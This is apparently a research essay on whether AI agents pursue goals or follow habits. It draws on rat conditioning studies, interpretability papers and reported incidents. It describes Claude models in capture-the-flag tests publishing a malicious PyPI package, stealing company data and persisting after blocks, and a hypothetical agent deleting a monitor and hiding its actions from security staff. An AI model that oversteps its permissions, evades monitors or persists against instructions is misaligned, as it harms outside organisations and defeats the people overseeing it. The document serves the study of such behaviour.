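Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran this experiment in 1981 with an extra control. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and got another kind free. The experimenters then used illness to put each rat off one of the two foods. Rats put off the earned food pressed less than rats put off the free food. A general effect of illness would have reduced pressing in both groups, so the rats seem to have been pressing to get the particular food they earned.

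In 1982, Adams found that the effect of devaluing the food depended on how much the rats had been trained. After 100 rewarded presses, devaluation reduced pressing. After 500, rats went on pressing about as much as rats that still liked the food. The same lever press can therefore be a goal-directed action in one rat and a habit in another. Dickinson later argued that the habit forms because a well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, not because of the amount of training itself. At a steady rate, the rat no longer experiences how changes in its pressing affect how much food it gets.

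A habit can also include different responses to different signals. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press one lever in response to one signal and a second lever in response to another. After the experimenters devalued the food, the rats still chose the correct lever for each signal and pressed it as much as untreated rats did. They pressed less only in a later test in which the food returned. An AI agent that picks the right command for each error message could likewise be acting from habit.

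One sequence can contain both kinds of step. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1, but enhanced by D2, receptor antagonists*, devaluing the food reduced the rats' visits to the tray where it arrived, but not their lever pressing. An investigator who tested only one of these steps would conclude either that the rats cared about the food or that they didn't, depending on which step it was.

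Contingency degradation leaves the food attractive but removes the link between pressing and getting it. The size of this link is often written:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose that the rat has a 5% chance of getting food in each second when it presses, and no chance in other seconds. ΔP is then 0.05. If the experimenters add a 5% chance of free food in every second without a press, ΔP falls to zero, even though food follows a press as often as before. A rat that presses to get food now has no reason to press, but if rewards simply strengthen whatever the rat just did, they still strengthen its pressing.

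In 1980, Lynn Hammond gave free water to thirsty rats that had learned to press a lever for it, and they pressed less. But free rewards might also reduce pressing by satisfying the rat or keeping it busy eating or drinking. To control for this, experimenters can train the rat on two levers that deliver different foods, then give away only one of the foods. Two levers also help in devaluation experiments, because general sluggishness would affect pressing on both. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure on Adaptive Decision-Making* reports that after rats ate their fill of one of two foods, they pressed the lever for that food less than the other lever in a five-minute test without rewards.

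### The same tests for a language-model agent

Testers could devalue the outcome for the coding agent by keeping the machine and project the same but adding a note that test speed no longer matters because the company will replace the tests next week. If the agent deletes the monitor as often as before, it probably wasn't doing so to speed up the tests. Testers could degrade the contingency by moving the monitor to a separate computer, so that deleting it would save no time, and saying so in the documentation. The user would still want fast tests.

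Testers should judge the agent by its first attempt, before it sees the result of deleting the monitor. Otherwise it could learn during the run that the deletion doesn't help, just as a rat could learn during the test that its food has become repellent.

Language models are easier to test than rats in one respect, because they can learn about a change by reading a sentence. But the sentence can have unintended effects. A note about where the monitor runs also draws attention to the monitor, which alone may make the agent more careful. Testers therefore need a comparison run with a note that mentions the monitor just as prominently but doesn't change how useful deleting it would be.

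If Dickinson's explanation carries over to AI training, habits are most likely in steps that training never varied. An agent that cleared background processes at the start of every successful training run had no chance to learn what happens when it leaves them alone. This is only an analogy, since reinforcement learning changes a model's weights differently from how a rat's brain learns, but it suggests where investigators could look first.

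### Two causal definitions and a mouse on ice

Two formal definitions make the idea of dropping a useless step more precise. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way the rest of the time. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

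Heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Heading left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If there is cheese to the right, a mouse that wants it will head right, but so will a mouse that has a habit of turning right. The two behave differently if the ground is so icy that a mouse slides the opposite way from where it heads three times out of four. A cheese-seeking mouse that knows about the ice will head left, because that will usually take it right, while the mouse with the habit will still head right.

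The mouse has to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues suppose that it learns through repeated trials, and they distinguish this from a case where the change comes after the mouse has settled on its behavior. A mouse that heads right on ice it has never encountered might be badly informed rather than acting from habit.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good, provided it brought about that outcome whenever the chosen action would. If heading left brought the mouse cheese whenever heading right would have, left would also be worth 0.70, and the mouse would have no reason to prefer right. The mouse therefore intended to get the cheese.

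If a bell in the right-hand square rang when the mouse arrived, the ringing would be a side effect. The mouse would still go right even if going left also rang the bell whenever going right would have, because left would still be worth only 0.30. Ward and colleagues' own example is a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbor's car in the process. He would still have set the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway, but not if the money had been certain to arrive anyway.

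The definition also applies to intermediate steps. A robot fetching coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and avoid being switched off. If somebody else had already ground the beans, the robot could skip that step, so having the beans is an intended means. The free food in a contingency degradation experiment is much the same, since it arrives whether or not the rat presses the lever.

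An agent can have several reasons for the same action. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and who wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. To handle such cases, they look for the smallest set of outcomes that would together change the choice. If the coding agent deletes the monitor both to speed up the tests and to avoid being recorded, it might still delete the monitor when given a faster computer, even though speed was one of its reasons.

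Trained AI systems are a difficult case for the first definition. Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by reinforcement learning are not agents on their own, because their behavior is fixed after training. The system and its training process together do count as an agent, since training in a different world would have produced different behavior. The wasp's routine is similar if evolution shaped it to feed the larvae but the wasp can't adjust it. Ward and colleagues argue that language models, unlike most trained systems, adapt to new information in the prompt.

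They tried their definition on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. On their definition, this is evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user emergency help. In another conversation, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana." It stopped hinting once the user said the word but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead, which shows that it wasn't reacting to just any fruit.

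In another of their tests, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied literally, the definition gives the awkward result that GPT-4 originally intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues think the added sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm, either of which would mean that the edit changed more than the outcome.

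These demonstrations used single conversations, and a collection of habits could have produced some of them. Medical advice often distinguishes between people who have already called an ambulance and people who haven't, so a model could have learned a separate response to each. The test is more informative when the model is unlikely to have seen the change in training.

### Why a long sequence is weak evidence

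An agent can take many steps toward a harmful outcome without planning them, even though a longer sequence looks more deliberate. Language models learn from text that contains complete procedures for many tasks, including installing software, moving a database and breaking into a network. A typical account of a break-in might describe scanning the network, finding a password, logging in, copying files and then clearing the logs. A model that has learned this order may clear the logs only because that step usually comes next.

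Suppose an agent has taken the first of ten steps. If each remaining step had a one in ten chance of being the next one by accident, the whole sequence would have a probability of one in a billion. That may seem like overwhelming evidence of a plan, but accident is the wrong alternative. If the agent is following a learned script in which each step leads to the next 90% of the time, the probability is:

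0.9⁹ = 0.39

An agent with a real plan might take these exact steps half the time. The likelihood ratio between plan and script is then 0.5 / 0.39, or about 1.3, so the steps are almost no evidence of a plan. A longer sequence would be better evidence only if a script would be likely to fail partway through.

A better sign of planning is how well the steps fit an unusual situation. If a machine stores its logs in an unusual folder, an agent following a script may still clear the usual one, while a planning agent that knows where the logs are will clear the correct one. But one unnecessary step doesn't show that the agent had no plan, because it may have been wrong about where the logs were.

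A written plan has the same weakness when used as evidence. Models have read many numbered plans, and developers often train or instruct agents to write one before they start. The plan may guide what the agent does next, or writing it may just be part of the routine.

An agent that follows a script may still have a goal. Someone cooking from a recipe may not know why the dough has to rest for an hour, and would let it rest even if the flour didn't need it. That step fails the test for means-end structure, but the cook would abandon the recipe if the guests canceled. Investigators therefore need to test the whole sequence as well as each step, or they may mistake an agent that uses a ready-made method for one that has no goal.

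### Evidence of planning inside language models

Researchers can also look for plans inside a model. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, studied Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into a large number of features, some of which correspond to recognizable words or ideas. They counted the model as planning if it met two conditions:

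1. while the model is choosing its next word or symbol, a feature already favors one that will appear later, and
2. suppressing that feature changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and keeps the later word from appearing.

If the feature matters only immediately before the later word, the model is improvising.

In one task, the model had to write Python code that sorts pairs by their second item, which Python numbers as 1. When the model was choosing a comma early in the line, a feature was already making the "1" several symbols later more likely. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the code failed. This resembles outcome devaluation, since the model dropped the earlier step once the researchers had weakened the later one.

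The researchers ran this analysis on 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. They found no clear rule for when the model planned and when it improvised. A version of the model that had not been trained on examples of following instructions solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It did plan on many of these tasks, sometimes toward the wrong symbol.

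The same method found no planning when Gemma wrote a rhyming couplet about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it. An earlier study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings before starting the second line, and that suppressing "rabbit" led to a different line ending in "habit." Gemma also ended its line with "habit," but the features for that word had an effect only at the last moment. Two models can therefore produce equally good rhymes when only one has planned, and a reader can't tell which one from the finished text.

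The results have clear limits. Suppressing a feature sometimes turned the output into nonsense, which makes it hard to tell whether the researchers had removed a plan or just damaged the model. They also left out cases where the later word already appeared in the prompt. Looking a few symbols ahead in a line of code is very different from planning a series of commands over an hour, so the study provides little evidence about how often large agents plan.

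In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behavior and examined its internal representations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigate small grids to a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. It made more mistakes on larger and more maze-like grids, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that it wasn't relying on familiar layouts.

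The researchers also tested directly whether the model would drop a useless step. In one grid, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to collect a key to open it, which it did in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model collected the key in only 17% of runs.

That is good evidence that the model usually took the key as a means of reaching the goal. The remaining 17% looks more like habit. Some of these pickups could have been accidental, because the model picked up the key automatically if it entered the key's square, but 75% of its inefficient moves went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A third grid had two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than when there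 was no key.

The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict particular information from a network's internal activity. One probe, using activity from before the model began its reasoning, identified what was in each square with about 70% accuracy. It was often imprecise about the positions of the model and the goal, but its best guesses were within two squares on average.

This coarse map helped explain the model's mistakes. An average of 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered. In those cases the model may have been heading for the goal with poor information, but it would seem to lack purpose to anyone who only compared its moves with the best route.

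Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves. After the model had reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Guessing is a lenient comparison, though, because a probe could beat it by learning that routes often continue in a straight line.

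A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activity in every layer at once and at certain points in the text. The model's behavior with the key is therefore stronger evidence of means-end structure than anything the probes found.

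### Clean and messy goal-directedness

A model that leaves a useless key alone in most runs but goes after it in others fits neither category well. The philosopher Carlsmith offers a way to think about such cases in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*. In a system with clean goal-directedness, the goal is separate from the knowledge and reasoning that serve it, so in principle one could replace the goal without changing anything else. In a messy system, the pursuit of a goal comes from a mix of impulses and rules of thumb, and the goal is hard to separate from the skills. Carlsmith says he isn't fully clear on the distinction. He sees sphexishness as a spectrum and suspects that people are somewhere in the middle.

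People can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also take a cookie because they happened to walk past the jar. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, even though the same instincts would fail in another market. Carlsmith expects AI systems to face similar pressures, which favor explicit reasoning when environments vary and rules of thumb when a system must act quickly in a narrow range of environments. A coding agent might therefore handle routine setup by habit and plan only when something unusual comes up.

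A messy agent can still be unsafe, as humans can. A single test is less reliable for such an agent because it can keep some useless steps and drop others while pursuing the same outcome. Testing several steps over many runs gives a better picture than looking for one decisive failure.

Whether an agent is planning or repeating learned steps may also affect which goals it could plausibly have. Carlsmith focuses mainly on scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A scheming system has to be ready to abandon its good behavior, so that behavior can't consist entirely of fixed habits, as an ordinary helpful assistant's could. Carlsmith thinks there is at least some case that scheming requires cleaner goal-directedness. If he's right, an agent that keeps up its good habits even where they serve no purpose is somewhat less likely to be a schemer,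 but it could still pursue its assigned task recklessly.

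## Replanning and persistence when a route is blocked

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example tries to delete the monitor and the company's filter refuses the command. The agent can issue the same command again, change a detail of it, take a different route, try to get something it now needs, or stop. Each response is some evidence about whether the agent was pursuing an outcome, but some are much stronger evidence than others.

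### Five responses to an obstacle

An AI that repeats a failed step resembles William James's iron filings, which keep pressing against a card that covers the magnet. Repetition is only weak evidence of a habit, because it is often sensible. A download that fails on a busy network may well work the second time. But if a filter always blocks a command, a fortieth identical attempt is much harder to explain as the pursuit of a goal.

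Varying the step means keeping the method and changing a detail, such as the order of the options in the command. The failure has clearly had some effect on the agent. But trial and error can also be a habit, as when a fly at a window hits the glass in a new place each time and gets no closer to the open door.

Trying a different route after being blocked is stronger evidence of a goal than retrying the same one. If an agent fails to delete a monitor and then tries to overwrite it with an empty file, the obvious explanation is that it is pursuing the result, since the two actions have little else in common. The main exception is when the second route is a standard fallback. Programming guides often recommend a second installer if the first one fails, and a model that has learned from thousands of such guides may switch installers out of habit.

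An agent creates a new subgoal when it sets out to get something it had no use for before the obstacle appeared. If deleting the monitor requires an administrator's password and the agent starts looking for one, the search makes sense only as a means to something else. But an investigator should check whether the error message mentioned a password, because a model that only tries to supply whatever is named in the latest message would also look for one.

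Stopping is the hardest response to interpret. The agent may never have cared about the outcome, may have run out of ideas, or may have taken the refusal as an instruction to stop. It may also have a goal and have correctly concluded that it can't achieve it, in which case we would expect a goal-directed agent to give up.

Replanning around an obstacle can be strong evidence of a goal and still be what people want from a system. In an experiment in *MoMa-MO* (2026), a robot pushed a box blocking its way, but the box barely moved because it held a heavy load the robot didn't know about. The robot's planner, a language model with a record of the failed push, chose a detour in all ten trials and never proposed pushing the box again.

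### Loops in a sliding puzzle

Bare repetition is easy to find in language models under the right conditions. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. In one experiment, a program showed the model the current board, a list of legal moves and the previous move. The model picked a move and the program made it. This was repeated up to 50 times, although even the hardest 8-puzzles can be solved in 31 moves.

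No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, returned to a board position it had already visited in 100% of runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually avoided loops but wandered until it ran out of moves. On average, it made nearly 47 legal moves per puzzle and ended only about six moves closer to the solution.

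Schepanowski and Ling take the loops as a sign of weak planning. The loops are poor evidence that the models had no goal. Each request showed only the current board and the last move, and the model could answer only with a single number, so it had no record of earlier boards. Without that record, even a model with a goal would probably keep repeating the same mistakes. The robot in the other experiment could replan because its planner had a record of what had gone wrong. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro also made fairly efficient progress toward the solution before they began to loop.

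Models sometimes fail to get around a visible obstacle. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) waited until a model was about to write a line of code, such as one that counts the words beginning with a vowel, and then wrote the start of the line themselves. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B finished the line correctly 97% of the time after a helpful start, 63% after a slightly awkward one such as "0 +", and 15% after a misleading one. The model could always have recovered from a misleading start, for instance by multiplying the unwanted part by zero. Across the seven models in the study, the success rate on misleading starts ranged from 8% to 21%.

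In these failures, the model had not necessarily lost its goal. The researchers had found a small set of network components whose activity they could translate into a description of what the model was about to do. After "0 +", the model often wrote a meaningless complex number, while the description still read "I'm counting unique elements in a list using a set." Doubling the output of these components fixed some of the failed lines, and the model often resumed the task on the next line. The models were fairly small and had no chance to reason first, so we can infer little about large agents from their success rates. But the failures show that a system can fail to adapt to an obstacle while some representation of its goal is still active.

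### More than a thousand actions to publish one package

The most detailed published evidence about persistence in large agents comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine in an invented scenario and retrieve hidden information called the flag. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

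The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Within its first 69 actions, the model reached the real internet and decided to get the flag by publishing a harmful software package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. It expected the target machine to install the package. It did not publish the package until around action 1,400.

Most of the actions in between went into getting an account on PyPI. An account needed an email address, so the model tried one email provider after another until about action 300. An email address seemed to need a phone number, so it looked for one until about action 560. When it couldn't find a free number, it tried to get money to pay for one, and that failed as well. It then went back to email providers, found a free one that PyPI accepted, and opened the account. At its deepest, the chain of means looked like this:

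money → phone number → email address → account → package → flag

Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to get into that company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the model was preparing another one when the session timed out.

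Trying many email providers is varying a step, while getting a phone number and getting money are new subgoals. The return to email after the model failed to get money is probably the most revealing part. A model that only reacted to the latest request on the screen could have gone from the account to the money, because each site requires the next item, but it wouldn't have gone back to email when it couldn't get the money. The simplest explanation is that the model was still trying to get the account so that it could publish the package. This was only one run, but in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

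### Three models that lost their way to the target

The second incident involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It worked on the exercise as intended until its target machine, which was set to run for only 24 hours, shut down. The model noticed this at action 486 and searched for the machine. It found the internet, spent about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) considering whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. The model then mistook some neighboring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into one. At action 1,238, it recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it.

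Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the right target without finding the flag. Then it came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded the company's user records, deleted an account, and stopped only when it lost access. Four runs of this exercise targeted the same company.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its access to its target by giving the target a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model realized it could no longer solve the exercise and issued a command to abort, but a fault in the test software kept the command from working. It tried to abort seven more times. Meanwhile, it looked for other ways to reach the target and then for other machines, broke into an outside system, and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

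Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), written before the Opus 4.6 incident was discovered, described the events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, the company had changed its view and attributed them partly to recklessness, which it defines as a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. In both reports, it found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task.

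### What made the models stop

Anthropic tested how firmly the models stuck to their course by resampling, or rerunning a model from a chosen point in a recorded transcript, often after an edit. In one set of reruns, the researchers added signs that Mythos 5 was on the real internet. At the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, these signs raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Whether or not the model sincerely believed that the internet was simulated, adding doubt about it didn't change how often it went ahead.

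When a more explicit edit made a line of output state that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22% of these runs, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

The research model reacted in a similar way. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it didn't attack them in any of the reruns. Instead, in every run, it began searching for other targets that might be simulated. This is good evidence of a goal, because the model changed its route but kept looking for the flag. It also indicates that attacking real companies wasn't the goal, since the model dropped them once it was sure they were real.

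Adding signs that the target was a real company made little difference to Opus 4.7, as expected, since it had already written that the company was real. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited reruns and about 67% of those in which the researchers added a registration record for a business several years old. The model persisted less when access was explicitly prohibited. A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted lowered the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read data. A note from the user prohibiting access lowered the rate to 0%.

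The researchers also replayed the incidents with an automatic monitor, similar to the filter in the coding example, that blocks dangerous commands and gives the model the reason. After a block, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action with a simple change, and the monitor blocked that too. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company and went back to gathering information. The research model rarely tried to continue after a block, although the monitor caught just 7% of its actions. Anthropic ran only a limited number of these tests, but they suggest that the same obstacle can lead one model to vary its approach and another to stop.

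### Context momentum

All of this persistence might have a less purposeful cause. Context momentum, a model's tendency to continue the pattern of its own recent text, could make it keep trying to publish a package whatever the outcome of each attempt.

Anthropic tested this by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns. The rate fell to 55% with one of the model's turns between the reminder and the next action, 45% with two, and 40% with three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. The research model and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern.

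That is a steep decline over three turns, in a run of nearly 1,900 actions. But the researchers inserted the reminder into a finished transcript, so in the turns after it the model carries on as if it hadn't read the instruction. A model that reads this transcript may infer that the instruction doesn't apply. The reminder might also have less effect simply because it is further back. Putting three turns of unrelated, harmless work after the reminder would help to separate these explanations. If the model still stopped 90% of the time, its own record of misconduct would be the likely cause of the decline.

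There is independent evidence that a model's history can make it drift from its goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents ran a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximize profit. Recent models stuck to this goal well under pressure, but they often drifted when they took over a transcript in which a weaker agent had already done so. The effect depended heavily on the setting, and results differed in a simulated emergency room.

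Giving a different model the same history can help separate momentum from goals. If the text alone drives the behavior, most models should carry on. Anthropic gave other Claude models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the decision to publish. Mythos 5 itself held back on the next turn in about 23% of reruns, while most other models did so in 53% to 85%, and two did so every time. On the research model's transcript, however, the newer Claude Opus 5 went ahead almost every time, just as the research model did. A history may also influence a model less if that model didn't write it, so this comparison may understate the effect of momentum.

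Starting from a blank transcript is a cleaner test, because there is no earlier misconduct for the model to continue when the run begins. In simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The difference between the models is more informative than the exact rates, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior and models that called the environment fake were correct.

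Momentum also explains a thirtieth attempt at an email provider better than it explains turning to phone numbers. And Mythos 5 kept trying to publish the package after the software compacted the transcript, which normally means replacing older text with a summary. The compaction happened around action 870, more than 500 actions before Mythos 5 published the package. A summary can pass on a plan, so this isn't decisive.

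Sen Sharma and colleagues offer another reason for doubt. They argue that a language model re-reads its goal from the task description at each step and compares it with the progress so far, because it can't maintain the goal over a long stretch of text. When they replaced a model's internal record of the task description with one from a different task, its next action changed accordingly. Replacing only the record of its progress had little effect in most of the models they tested. If large agents work the same way, the assigned task still drives their behavior after a thousand actions, and they use the recent text mostly to track their progress.

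Context momentum is real and probably explains why Mythos 5 so easily ignored a reminder it would otherwise have obeyed, but it doesn't explain how the model kept finding new routes to the same package.

### No way to stop

An agent may also continue because nobody gave it a way to quit. To test this, Anthropic reran the research model with an added instruction that it could use a command to end the task, without penalty, if a failure in the environment made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. In reruns that started when the model discovered that its target had gone down, it quit within four turns 100% of the time. In reruns that started later, when it was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

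Without that option, the research model rarely stopped. In the original run, it backed away once it recognized a real company, but when the researchers reran that moment, it did so within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. What this means for a longer run depends on whether the decisions are independent. If every ten actions bring a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, then:

Stopping within 100 actions: 1 − 0.945¹⁰ = 0.43

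Stopping within 500 actions: 1 − 0.945⁵⁰ = 0.94

If the model instead decides once and sticks to that decision, the chance stays near 5.5% however long the run lasts. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The abort results are strong evidence that the research model wasn't determined to get the flag no matter what. They don't show that the missing command was the only problem, because the added instruction also told the model that the environment might fail and that giving up was acceptable. A model that mainly aims to do what its user wants would respond to that information even if it could already have stopped without the command.

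An agent may also fail to stop properly when it has a way to quit. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) made some ordinary computer tasks impossible, for example by asking an agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had a set procedure for abandoning a task. It identified the real obstacle in 54 of 64 cases (84.4%) but stopped properly in only 26 (40.6%). Stopping properly also required giving the right reason and not making up a result, so not all of the gap comes from cases where the agent kept going.

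Changing the agent's instructions and surrounding software, without retraining the model, raised the rate of proper stopping on a set of terminal tasks from 45.3% to 93.8%. But the researchers had used those same tasks to choose the changes. When they made similar changes for customer-service tasks, the agent stopped properly on new impossible tasks no more often than before, and its success rate on new feasible ones fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. Making an agent stop more readily may also make it stop on tasks it could have completed.

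The lack of an exit fits the Opus 4.6 incident best, since the model tried to exit eight times. Even there, it explains only why the model stayed active, not what it did. An agent that can't end its session can still write that it has finished and leave other people's computers alone. The explanation has little support for Mythos 5. The model still had a plan it expected to work, and the published account of its run describes no attempt to quit.

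### Training that rewards never giving up

Developers want agents that can work for hours without help, but training for that may produce agents that keep going when they should stop. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), a commentary, describes one such agent, an internal model that OpenAI had trained to work for long periods without giving up. When the model reached the limits of its test environment, it tried to get past them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

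Anthropic gives a more specific account of how this may have affected Mythos 5. It had built some training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and it rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. Anthropic chose the version without them because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that such tasks made models lazy. It now considers that choice a mistake.

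The best evidence for that judgment comes from a training experiment. A version given more of this kind of training had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the final Mythos 5, trained from the same midway point, scored 4. The scale measures how a model reasons its way into continuing, which is related to persistence but not the same. The released models also differ in the expected direction. In simulated tasks that could be finished only by breaking out of the environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. But much else changed between those two models, and the older Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70%.

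Training could explain an agent's persistence whether it produced a goal or a habit. If it produced a habit of trying, the agent should keep going after the outcome has lost its value, as the overtrained rats did. Testers could check this by telling the model that someone has already submitted the flag and the exercise has closed, then seeing whether it still looks for an email address.

The results closest to such a test are evidence against a pure habit. The research model abandoned the exercise when permitted to, Opus 4.6 tried to abandon it unprompted, and Mythos 5 dropped its original route once it had a plain statement that the machine was real. It seems more likely that training taught these models to pursue assigned tasks very hard, and taught Mythos 5 too little about when to accept failure.

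### An impossible task

Three of the four incidents began when the model couldn't make progress inside the exercise. The research model's target had shut down, Opus 4.6 had cut off its own target, and Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions without making progress. OpenAI saw something similar before its models broke into Hugging Face. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, 198 of the 989 tasks in the test, or about 20%, had not been solved by any of the models. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on a message board. Agents would naturally discuss the problems they were stuck on, so the figure doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the break-in, but OpenAI considers them a substantial contributor.

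To test this explanation, an investigator could run the same exercise with a solution that the agent can reach within the rules. If the agent takes that solution and leaves everything else alone, it originally broke the rules because it had no permitted solution. If it still goes outside the rules, it is probably pursuing something there. Opus 4.7 and the research model both did long stretches of permitted work before breaking the rules, which suggests the first result, but the experiment is still needed.

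Mythos 5 fits this explanation less well. By action 69 it had already chosen to publish the package, before it had much time to fail at anything else, and Anthropic thinks that publishing it inside the simulation may even have been the intended solution. The obstacles that took up the next 1,300 actions came from PyPI and the email providers.

An impossible task can't explain an agent's behavior without a goal, because a blocked route matters only to a system that was already pursuing one. An impossible task also doesn't force an agent to break the rules. Models responded differently to the simulated tasks with no permitted solution, and the share of runs in which a model tried to break out ranged from none to 70%. The search for an email address can't show whose goal Mythos 5 was serving, since a model that wanted the stolen login details for itself would also have needed an address.

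## Consistency with one preference across unrelated actions

Replanning can reveal a goal within a single task, but a goal can also show up across otherwise unrelated actions that all favor the same outcome. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example deletes the monitor on Monday. On Tuesday it schedules a long job for 3 a.m., when nobody on the security team is working. On Wednesday, while tidying a settings file, it shortens the time the company keeps its logs, and on Thursday it advises a manager to drop a code review. Each action has an ordinary explanation, such as cheaper computing at night. But all four make it less likely that anyone will see what the agent does, and a preference for being unobserved would explain them all.

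Repeating one act is much weaker evidence, because an agent that deletes the monitor in every job may just have a quirk. A shared character is harder to rule out. This is a general manner of acting, such as carelessness or rudeness, that affects many actions without serving any outcome. For example, a careless agent might well do all four things on the list.

### The reversal test

To distinguish a preference from a quirk or a character, an investigator can change the circumstances so that the same actions have the opposite effect on the outcome. A man who takes the long way to the printer may be avoiding a colleague. If the colleague moves to a desk on the long route, the man will switch to the short one if he is avoiding him, but keep taking the long one if he likes the walk.

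For the coding agent, the company could staff the security desk at night and leave it empty during the day, and say so in the documentation. It could also arrange for a person to review the whole job whenever the monitor stops. An agent that prefers to be unobserved should now run its long jobs in the daytime and leave the monitor alone. A careless agent, or one with a quirk about monitoring programs, has no reason to change.

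A reversal goes further than the devaluation experiments with rats because it makes an action counterproductive, not just useless. An agent may stop doing something useless for many reasons, including distraction, but there are few explanations other than a goal for switching to the opposite action. As with devaluation, the agent has to know about the change, and testers need a comparison run, here with a note that mentions the security desk but doesn't change its hours.

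### Why one act says little about a person

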